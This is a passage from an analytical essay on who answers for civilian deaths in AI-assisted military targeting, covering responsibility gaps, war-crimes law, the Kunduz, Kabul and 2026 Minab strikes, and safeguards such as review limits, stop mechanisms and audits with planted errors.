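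Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and they did not send it into battle. The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will miss, but blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of its own choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

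The argument is weaker for orchestration software that waits for approval. The error at the clinic came from an old map entry and a rushed review, both of which people can understand. Commanders can also know how often a program fails without being able to predict each failure. People can reasonably criticize a commander for accepting a known failure rate.

Sparrow's argument is stronger when the program attacks without approval in conditions that nobody tested. The commander can then only guess at the error rate, but can still deserve blame for choosing to rely on a guess.

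In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens argued that the responsibility gap could be closed if a person of sufficiently high rank agreed in advance to accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon, including for acts that the person neither ordered nor foresaw. Anyone who wanted the authority to deploy the weapon would have to accept the blame for what it did.

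Navies already have something like this. US Navy regulations call a captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute". In June 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* was asleep in his cabin when his ship collided with a container ship, and seven sailors died. The Navy removed him from command and brought criminal charges against him, but dropped the charges in 2019.

That case suggests that someone who agrees in advance to answer for everything that happens under their command can fairly be removed from it, because holding a command is a privilege. Imprisoning the person is much harder to justify without proof of personal fault. The agreement also has little value if the officer who signs it is too junior to have chosen the software, the number of reviewers or the pace of the attacks.

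### Blaming the nearest person

Investigators may also be too quick to blame somebody. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, compares a human operator with little control over an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

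Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of a plane they had seldom flown by hand at high altitude. The pilots made serious mistakes, but designers and airlines had helped create the situation that led to them.

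At the port, the approving officer is the obvious person to hold responsible, because the officer's name is on the strike. Nobody's name is on the ranking rule, and the commander's limit on review time may appear only in a staff email. Having a "human in the loop" can therefore shield everyone else from blame even when it does not prevent a bad strike.

Operators are sometimes at fault, however, and the idea should not excuse an officer who had an hour to check the image and never opened it. An exercise with planted errors could help show whether an operator was at fault. If nine out of ten competent officers miss the clinic under the same conditions, punishing the one who was on duty will not make the next strike safer. That officer has much more to explain if nine out of ten notice it.

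### War crimes and the attacker's state of mind

An attack can break the law of war without anyone having committed a war crime. Rona (2026) draws this distinction in *The Iranian School Strike* when discussing the bombing of the school in Minab. The difference is mainly what the attackers knew and intended. Boothby (2026) writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the strike appears to have breached the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects. It would be the war crime of attacking them only if somebody intentionally directed it at them with the required knowledge.

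The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction, and an honest mistake of fact can rule one out if it means the person lacked them. An officer who sincerely believed the clinic was a barracks would probably have a defense, even if the belief was careless. The United States has not joined the treaty.

Some courts have accepted recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as enough for guilt. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in the *Galić* case for the crime of attacking civilians. But *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes* (Cox, 2021) found that international tribunals do this only under specific, limited conditions. A Lawfare article argues that people involved in the Minab strike could be guilty of a war crime if they acted recklessly enough.

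Even the lower standard is hard to apply to the six people at the port, because none of them knew all the relevant facts. The analyst knew that entries were old, the developer knew that the model confused ambulances with trucks, and the commander knew that reviews were short. Together, these facts amount to a serious danger, but criminal courts judge each defendant only on what that defendant knew.

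The case would change if the approving officer had seen a note that read "possible clinic" and approved the strike anyway. It would also change if earlier strikes had hit clinics for the same reason and the commander had kept the same pace.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Courts have worded the knowledge requirement in different ways. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a program cannot commit one. If neither the approving officer nor the missile crew is guilty of a crime, the doctrine gives no basis for convicting their commander.

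To be held responsible for a crime by subordinates, a commander must also have had effective control over the people who committed it. In a kill web, a headquarters may borrow a battery from another service for an afternoon and have no power to investigate or discipline its crew. Distance can also help the defense. In 2018, appeals judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties he faced in commanding troops in another country from afar.

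American commanders have an easier way to hold individuals accountable under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US forces. Article 92 covers disobeying orders and dereliction of duty, which can include neglect. *Minab Revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026) calls Article 92 a more realistic route to individual accountability in the Minab case than the Rome Statute, because prosecutors would need to prove that someone culpably neglected a duty, but not that they intended to hit a school.

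Who is disciplined depends on which duties the military has defined. If a regulation requires the map agency to recheck each entry every two years, the analyst who left this one unchecked for four has violated it. If no regulation sets a minimum time for approving a strike, the commander who allowed 15 seconds may have broken no specific rule. The military could then discipline the person with the most clearly defined duties, even if someone else did more to cause the strike.

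The military can also reprimand people, remove them from command or end their careers without a trial. These measures are quicker and need less proof, but they are often private, so the victims' families may never learn what happened.

### Claims against states and contractors

A claim against the state avoids much of the problem of many hands. Under the general rules of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and other official bodies. The families at the clinic would need to show that the attack broke international law, but not which of the six people was to blame. An attack on the wrong building is still the military's conduct even if the military relied on a contractor's software.

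Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces attack civilians because of an honest and reasonable mistake. *Mistakes in War*, a law article drafted in 2024, examines whether and when the law holds states as well as individuals responsible for such killings. The victims' families would also need a court that could hear their claims. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and US law generally keeps the government immune from damages claims over wartime combat.

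The families of the people aboard Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that *Vincennes* shot down, faced both kinds of obstacle. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the attack, without a judgment on who was at fault. The United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others, but did not admit legal liability.

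Some relatives also sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It held that the government's immunity for combat activities applied, and that the claims against the companies were also barred because they would have imposed on manufacturers a duty of care toward people the military attacked.

Another defense protects companies that build what the government asked for. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward, the Supreme Court set three conditions for avoiding liability for a design defect:

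- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the company warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

These conditions are easier to apply to a hatch than to a classifier. The Pentagon may specify a result, such as finding military trucks, and let the company choose the training data. The company would then struggle to show that the government had approved the design feature that made the classifier mistake ambulances for trucks. If the company knew about this weakness and left it out of the manual, it might also fail the third condition. But in a combat case, a court following *Koohi* might dismiss the claim before reaching these questions.

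The government can still enforce its contract with the company, for example by refusing payment or demanding repairs. That may improve the next version of the software, but it doesn't directly help the families.

### How the military handled Kunduz and Kabul

Long chains of small errors killed civilians before orchestration software was in wide use. On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity that ran it, had given the US military the hospital's coordinates. The intended target was a government compound a few hundred meters away that the Taliban had seized.

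US Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off early for an emergency without a full briefing, and the aircraft's computers did not have the no-strike list for the area. A fault then cut off their electronic messages and video link. After moving away to avoid a missile, they entered the target's coordinates and saw an open field. They searched for a building that matched a verbal description from Afghan forces and settled on the hospital.

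The American ground commander who approved the attack could not see the building. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the building's coordinates to their headquarters. The hospital was on a no-strike list there, but nobody noticed the match. Médecins Sans Frontières telephoned during the attack, but stopping it still took many minutes.

Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary punishments such as reprimands and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, acknowledged that some personnel had violated the law of war, but said this was not a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital.

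A kill web might have prevented this strike, because a computer can easily compare two sets of coordinates. But the radio fault could have kept it from doing so, depending on where the list was stored. Kunduz is strong evidence that automation did not create the problem of many hands.

The outcome in Kabul was more lenient. *Mistakes in War* recounts that an American drone strike there on August 29, 2021, killed ten civilians, including an aid worker for a US charity and seven children in his family. The Pentagon first said the strike had hit a terrorist threat, then later called it a "tragic mistake". Analysts had followed the aid worker's white Toyota for about eight hours and mistaken his ordinary errands for preparations for an attack.

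The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law. Surveillance video had shown a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but Said considered the child easy to miss in real time. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' recommendations, which did not include punishing anyone.

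Said's explanation is plausible, and punishing one analyst for a belief the whole team shared would have made that analyst a crumple zone in Elish's sense. But no one faced individual consequences, not even the people who designed a process in which nobody had the job of arguing that the car was harmless. Said recommended assigning that job in future strikes.

### The school in Minab

No published official finding establishes that software played a role in the strike on the elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026. The Pentagon had apparently not released its investigation by early December, and press accounts of it have changed over the year.

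In March, people briefed on the preliminary findings told the *New York Times* that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data already labeled the school a military target when the data reached Central Command, according to The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected ordinary human error, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Semafor, drawing on its own sources, gave the same view in its headline, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

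According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in September that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the note reportedly went unseen. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field.

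These details come from 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage. It says investigators also blamed too much reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

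The March and September accounts are compatible. People may have created the false label and failed to correct it, and others may then have trusted software to catch the mistake. That would be an error of omission, and it would not mean that Maven chose the school. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven's wide use in the campaign but doesn't establish what Maven did with this target.

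If the September account is right, responsibility depends on why the staff believed that Maven checked the age of its data. The belief could have come from Palantir's training, from a commander or from the staff's own experience with the program.

#### Who has answered so far

Nobody has publicly answered for the attack. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a September Associated Press report in Gulf News. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) notes that the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base.

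Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile site, according to Iran International's *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site* (2026). An official cited in Egypt Independent gave another reason for the delay, saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Investigators had already submitted their findings to Central Command in April.

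Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a hostile account relaying Bloomberg's reporting, states that the Minab school report had been nearly finished for months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers had reportedly told staff to hold it until after the November 3 elections. The article also cites a July CNN report that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review.

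In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base, and it attributed the strike to a reckless failure to verify the target. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, which are not legally binding.

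*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case. Recklessness depends on what particular people knew, and most of the evidence of that is in unpublished American records. If someone at Central Command knew that the target data were years out of date and approved the strike without rechecking them, the mission's conclusion would be much stronger. If each office believed that another had checked, the Minab case would look more like the clinic case.

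### Could logs reconstruct the attack?

Good records can correct even sincere witnesses, as when the tapes from *Vincennes* showed a climbing airliner where the crew remembered a diving fighter. But those tapes came from one ship, whereas a kill web's records are spread across every unit and company that took part, and the chain that struck the clinic may have existed for only ten minutes.

| What investigators need to know | Record they would need | Why it may be missing |
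|---|---|---|
| What data the program used | A copy of the map and sensor data at that moment | The agency has since corrected the entry |
| How the program was set up | Software version, thresholds and weights | The company has updated it, or a unit changed a setting |
| What the officer saw | The screen, including any alternatives and warnings | The log keeps only the decision |
| Who could have stopped the strike | Messages and delegations of authority | Some of them went by voice radio, or jamming cut the link |
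| The order of events | Times from synchronized clocks | One unit's clock was wrong |

The last row can decide a case. Suppose a drone crew logs a warning of a possible clinic at 2:03:10, and headquarters logs the approval at 2:03:25. The officer seems to have ignored a warning that was 15 seconds old. But if the drone's clock was 40 seconds slow, the crew sent the warning 25 seconds after the approval. The question is then why nobody stopped the missile, and that may have been someone else's job.

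If investigators have kept the same version of the software and the same data, they can run the program again and change one thing at a time, which they could never do with a human staff. Suppose the program gives a building 0.4 points if the map lists it as military, 0.2 if the classifier does, and another 0.2 if the two agree. Buildings that score at least 0.5 go on the target list.

| Version of events | Score | On the list? |
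|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 0.8 | Yes |
| Correct map, wrong classifier label | 0.2 | No |
| Old map, correct classifier label | 0.4 | No |
| Both errors, but no bonus for agreement | 0.6 | Yes |

Correcting either the map or the label would have kept the clinic off the list, so both errors were necessary for the strike. The bonus was a bad rule, but it did not put the clinic on the list. This evidence helps in judging each person individually, as Thompson wanted, and could spare the staff officer blame for the deaths.

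Rerunning the software can't fully settle the staff officer's role, because the bonus also moved the clinic up to third place, and the high rank may have made the approving officer less suspicious. Investigators can't rerun the approving officer's decision with the clinic ranked lower. They could show that version of the list to other officers, but those officers would not be in a war and might guess the purpose of the test. A log can record that the approving officer kept the image open for eight seconds, but not whether the officer was looking at it.

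When a machine-learning model labels an ambulance a "military truck", investigators may be able to reproduce the label exactly and still be unable to explain why the model produced it. This is a smaller obstacle to deciding who should answer than it seems, because they can test the model on a thousand other ambulances, find out how often it makes the mistake, and check whether the developer knew the rate and told the military.

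The people who hold the logs may also have reasons to keep them private. A company may treat its model as a trade secret, each military service may classify its own messages, and the headquarters that set the pace of approvals may run the inquiry. In the Minab case, the analyst's note remained for seven years in a system that the strike's planners did not use, and the public learned of it from officials who spoke to reporters.

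## What keeps a commander's authority real?

A commander's authority depends more on safeguards set before a strike than on good records that help explain a bad one afterwards. The commander has to decide in advance what the software may do, and reviewers need a fair chance of catching its mistakes. Often no rule will require these safeguards. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Directive does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action, so for now commanders may have to impose safeguards themselves.

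The table lists six safeguards. No armed force appears to have published a trial of any of them in a working targeting cell, so most of the evidence comes from accidents and civilian experiments.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Cost in speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on target type, area and duration | Attacks on things the commander never considered | None inside the limits, a new order outside them | The Patriot inquiries |
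| Command approval of scoring weights | An engineer's default deciding how much civilian harm counts | Perhaps an hour before the operation | Worked examples and staff experience |
| Review matched to the stakes | Hard cases getting as little time as easy ones | Small, if the sorting is right | Indirect and mostly civilian |
| Fresh approval after material changes | Attacks that nobody with authority has judged | Minutes per change | Legal reasoning |
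| Alternatives and uncertainty on screen | Approval of the only option in view | Seconds or minutes per plan | Experiments with mixed results |
| A working means to stop an attack | Harm after someone has noticed a mistake | Almost none until someone uses it | Failures such as Kunduz |

### Limits and weights set in advance

Limits on area and time reduce mistakes even if the software gets no better. Suppose a program may attack launchers in a district without further approval. Fifty different civilian trucks appear there each hour, and the program mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher. Over twelve hours, 600 trucks appear, and the chance of at least one wrongful attack is about 45%. If the commander halves the area and ends the permission after an hour, about 25 trucks appear and the chance falls to about 2.5%. But the program would then need a new order to attack a launcher that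 arrives in the second hour.

Limits on target type work best for objects that a machine can recognize and that are always military. After the Tornado shootdown, the British inquiry called for a similar narrowing of the criteria Patriot used to classify objects as missiles.

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany want limits even where the software makes no mistakes. Armed forces have never attacked every target the law allows, partly because they could not find them all, and software removes that restraint. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest presuming a software-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and that an enemy might respond by moving more troops in among civilians. A fixed threshold is also a poor substitute for judging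 proportionality, but it could work as an additional limit.

Scoring weights are harder for a commander to approve, because few people can tell whether 0.2 is a sensible value for *w*, the weight on civilian harm. The staff can translate the weight into a trade-off that an officer can accept or reject. In the earlier formula, a *w* of 0.2 makes one point on the harm index equal to 20 minutes of delay. The staff can also rerun last week's targets with the proposed weights and show the commander every case in which the recommended weapon changes. The commander should approve all the weights together, since raising the penalty for delay can undo a careful choice of *w*.

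### More time for the plans that need it

Suppose officers at the port review 60 plans an hour and spend six minutes on each, for a total of 360 minutes of work. If 45 of the plans are attacks on equipment in empty country, the officers could spend three minutes on each of those and 15 minutes on each of the other 15, which are near people's homes. The total would still be 360 minutes, but an officer would have time to ask for new images of a farmhouse.

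A civilian study suggests that reviewers might welcome checking selectively. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. These small workshops studied how people experienced the work, so they are weak evidence about how many errors each approach would catch.

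If the software decides which plans are easy, it could assign a three-minute review to a plan to attack a clinic that the map lists as a barracks. To check the sorting, officers could give a random tenth of the plans marked easy the full 15 minutes. This would add about 54 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy nearly one more officer.

More time doesn't guarantee a better review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, reports ambiguous evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias. Tired reviewers may need a break more than extra time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research center, describes a study in which airport screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more prohibited items after ten minutes. Their detection rate dropped by 2% and then fell faster as the shift went on. Headquarters could rotate reviewers between cases, but not during one, because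 an officer who has watched a launcher for an hour knows things that a replacement doesn't.

### Getting reviewers to think before they agree

Showing weapons X and Y side by side on screen helps only if the officer compares them. Psychologists have tried to encourage such comparisons with *cognitive forcing*, which means arranging a task so that people have to think before they accept advice.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested delayed AI advice on 199 online workers in the United States. The workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI advised them and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some workers saw its advice and reasons immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either.

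| Choosing the ingredient when the AI was wrong | Saw advice immediately | Had to answer, wait or click first | Had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong advice | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing helped, but people with no AI still did far better on these meals. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people given immediate advice and people under forcing did about equally well (56% and 57%), so forcing may have led people to reject some good advice. That could be acceptable for a planned strike, where a wrong approval may kill a family and a wrong refusal usually causes a delay.

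Workers gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so officers in a hurry would probably try to bypass them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can also raise mental load and make people perform worse.

At the port, an officer could look at the launcher, the farm and the available weapons, and choose a weapon before seeing the software's recommendation. If the two differed, the officer would have to look again. I expect this would be worth an extra minute for a strike on a fuel dump, but nobody appears to have tested it against an ordinary display with military staff. The West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice, but so did the civilians they were compared with, so we can't tell from that experiment how much answering first helped.

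Buçinca and colleagues also showed some workers the AI's confidence level whenever it was unsure. Those workers did no measurably better than the others who saw the advice immediately. A label such as "launcher, 62%" may therefore help an officer little by itself. It would probably help more to say what is uncertain, for instance that the only map entry for the building is four years old.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes civilian research in which an AI's explanations sometimes increased over-reliance on it, but reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer can easily check a dated photograph of the launcher, but a fluent paragraph about why the vehicle is probably a launcher is hard to check and may only make the officer more confident.

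The main military test of explanations is the Israeli experiment with a replica targeting system. Explanations made participants less averse to the software's advice, according to the abstract that Schneier reprinted. In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without AI labels on the objects. The labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes. An officer at a distant headquarters often sees much less, so labels could matter more there.

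**Training.** Kahn and colleagues could not prove that training explained the West Point cadets' better results, and the nine-country experiment suggests that a short course in AI might even backfire. Buçinca and colleagues report that, in medicine, measures applied at the moment of decision have improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias has. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognize when a system is behaving oddly, along with procedures that encourage critical use, and describes both as Israeli practice. This training sounds more useful than a lecture, but the article's description of it is not evidence that it works.

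### Changes after approval, and stopping an attack

If the software had to request approval for every small change of route, officers would soon approve the requests without reading them. The commander should therefore list the changes that require approval, such as a new target, a larger warhead, an earlier strike time or a higher estimate of civilian harm.

The software should also compare each new version of the plan with the one the commander approved, not just with the previous version. Suppose it must request approval again when expected casualties rise by 0.5. If the estimate rises from 1.0 to 1.4, then to 1.8 and then to 2.2, no single step triggers a request, even though the expected harm has more than doubled. Comparing each version with the approved plan would pause the attack at 1.8 until someone reviewed it. If nobody answers the request, an attack on a building or launcher should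 lapse.

A stop button is useful only if its signal reaches the weapon in time. Suppose a drone crew sees a school bus pull up beside a targeted launcher 90 seconds before a guided missile is due to hit. The warning takes 20 seconds to reach headquarters, an officer takes 30 seconds to decide, and the order takes 60 seconds to reach the missile's operator. The whole process takes 110 seconds, so the missile hits 20 seconds before the order arrives. If the drone crew can contact the operator directly and either is authorized to abort, the missile can probably still be turned away. An unguided rocket can't be diverted after launch, so officers need to see how late each attack can still be stopped.

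The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for switching off the functions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. But switching off the planning program in a kill web would not recall the orders it has already sent to several batteries. Units need to practice stopping the whole chain, preferably without warning and with one radio link down. They need to practice often, because 20 successful drills in a row are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 14%.

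### Audits with planted errors

Airports already use threat image projection to test whether baggage screeners are paying attention. Software adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the software added it.

Maguire and Dunn evaluated an early version for the US Federal Aviation Administration. The screeners used a machine that detected explosives automatically, and they had to tell real threats from harmless bags that set it off. An officer who reviews a program's proposed targets has a similar job.

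The best evidence that such scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analyzed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry these items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images did better in the covert tests, and their odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in their score.

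Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. A headquarters should therefore use its own score to compare teams or track one over time, and assume that reviewers will miss more in war.

A small audit proves little about how often a team catches errors. Suppose a team reviews plans with 30 planted errors and catches 24, or 80%. The table gives the range of true detection rates reasonably consistent with this result, and the ranges for larger audits in which the team also catches 80%.

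| Errors planted | Errors caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 80% | About 63% to 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | About 71% to 87% |
| 300 | 240 | 80% | About 75% to 84% |

After the smallest audit, the team's true miss rate could be one error in ten or more than one in three. A second team that caught only 19 of 30 would look much worse, but two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time by chance.

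Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, if the images were not too easy. They recommend a stricter standard, which took 214 images on average, when scores have consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. An officer who reviews 80 plans a shift, 3% of them with planted errors, would need about 42 shifts to reach 100 planted errors and about 89 to reach 214. Auditing whole teams would give useful results much sooner.

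Planted errors also help keep reviewers alert, because they make errors less rare and give reviewers immediate feedback.

Armed forces can't simply copy the airports. Nobody is hurt if a screener misses a planted gun, but a fake target that a headquarters failed to catch could get people killed. Organizers should plant errors only in exercises, or in copies of old plans on a system with no link to any weapon. Officers may be more careful, though, when they know it's a test.

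The planted errors must also look real. Screeners at one airport judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. A military audit could use old map entries, ambulances labelled as trucks and schools missing from the map. The audit also needs plenty of sound plans, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so they could not tell from their scores whether screeners were doing this. If a team does badly, the commander can cut the number of plans it handles and test it again.

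### Who might do what in three settings

The table combines these safeguards for three kinds of attack. It is an illustration, not any armed force's policy.

| Setting | Software may do alone | A person must | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defense of a ship | Track objects, assign interceptors and fire at objects within preset limits on speed, height and course | Set the limits, turn automatic fire on and off, and decide about anything that could be a crewed aircraft | Defense continues until the preset time runs out |
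| Planned strike on a fuel dump | Collect images, check the no-strike list, draft plans and adjust routes | Confirm the target on a recent image, compare at least two weapons, order the strike and approve material changes | No strike |
| Missile launcher that stops briefly in a town | Find and follow it, alert an officer and list the weapons in range | Identify it on live video, judge the danger to people nearby, choose the weapon, order this one attack and watch until impact | No strike |

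The ship gets the most automation, for the same reasons as the port under missile attack. But the limits on automated attacks have to be tight enough to exclude an airliner like Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing at about 380 knots. Such limits may also exclude slow drones, so the captain would need a separate rule for those.

For the fuel dump, speed hardly matters, so there is little excuse for skipping a step. The town is the hardest case. If the launcher stays for ten minutes and the software needs one minute to find it and list the weapons, the officer has at most nine minutes to find out who is in the houses around it. If nine minutes isn't enough, the launcher escapes under these rules and may fire at the port an hour later. A commander who expected that could reasonably accept more doubt about who is in the houses, but a person would still have to make that decision.

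### Would a faster opponent win?

The objection that an enemy without such limits will shoot first has some force, but it applies to fewer attacks than its supporters suggest. NOTUS quotes a version of it from the American policy debate, that any discussion of limits has to include what adversaries are doing.

Commanders set limits and weights before the fighting, so these add no time to an attack that stays within them, and the ship can still fire automatically. In many other attacks, review does not limit the pace. Two officers on duty around the clock can review 480 plans a day at six minutes each. A force with only 100 missiles a day to fire will run out of them long before it runs out of approved targets.

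An enemy can also exploit a force that fires without checking, for example by using decoys. If 30 of 100 apparent launchers are inflatable copies, a force that fires one missile at each wastes 30. Reviewers who spot half the copies save 15 missiles, which helps as long as they don't also reject many real launchers.

The objection is strongest in an artillery duel, where waiting six minutes for a review may get a battery's crew killed. A commander can reduce that danger by approving return fire in advance, for the next hour, against guns that have just fired from an area the staff has already checked for civilians. If the guns fired from anywhere else, the crew would have to move before the review was finished, and some crews would not get away in time.

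These limits put the battery crews at greater risk. Under Additional Protocol I, however, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. A commander who sets the limits should tell the crews about the risk and plan for it, such as by giving them more vehicles and more places to move to. Otherwise, the officers reviewing the plans will be tempted to protect the crews by cutting the six minutes to one.
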